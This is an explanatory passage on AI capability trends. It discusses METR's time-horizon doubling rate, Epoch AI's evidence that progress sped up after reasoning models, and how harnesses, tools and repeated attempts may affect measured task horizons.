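In 2026, the loss began to fall seven times as fast, but METR's doubling time shortened only from 131 days to about 110, and even that comparison mixes different tasks and periods. In a similar mismatch, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for that mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the hypothesis is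 correct, two models with the same loss could have very different time horizons, depending on how much each gains from a long run.

There is also some evidence that tools and repeated attempts contributed to the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models write more before answering. Progress didn't accelerate on the fourth measure, where models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Agents may need tools and more attempts to benefit from the newer training. But Epoch AI also suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, in which case the models may have had less relevant practice.

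METR's trend can't show how much of the growth comes from combining skills and tools, because a time horizon measures the model and its harness together, and METR chooses a suitable harness for each model. METR found that commercial harnesses gave no measurable advantage over its own, so recent improvements in harnesses probably don't account for much of the growth. But all of these harnesses let the model use tools, read the results and try again. To measure how much these shared features contribute, METR would have to test an old model and a new one without them. If the new model's time horizon fell by a much larger factor, that would be evidence that newer models gain more from combining their abilities with tools and feedback.
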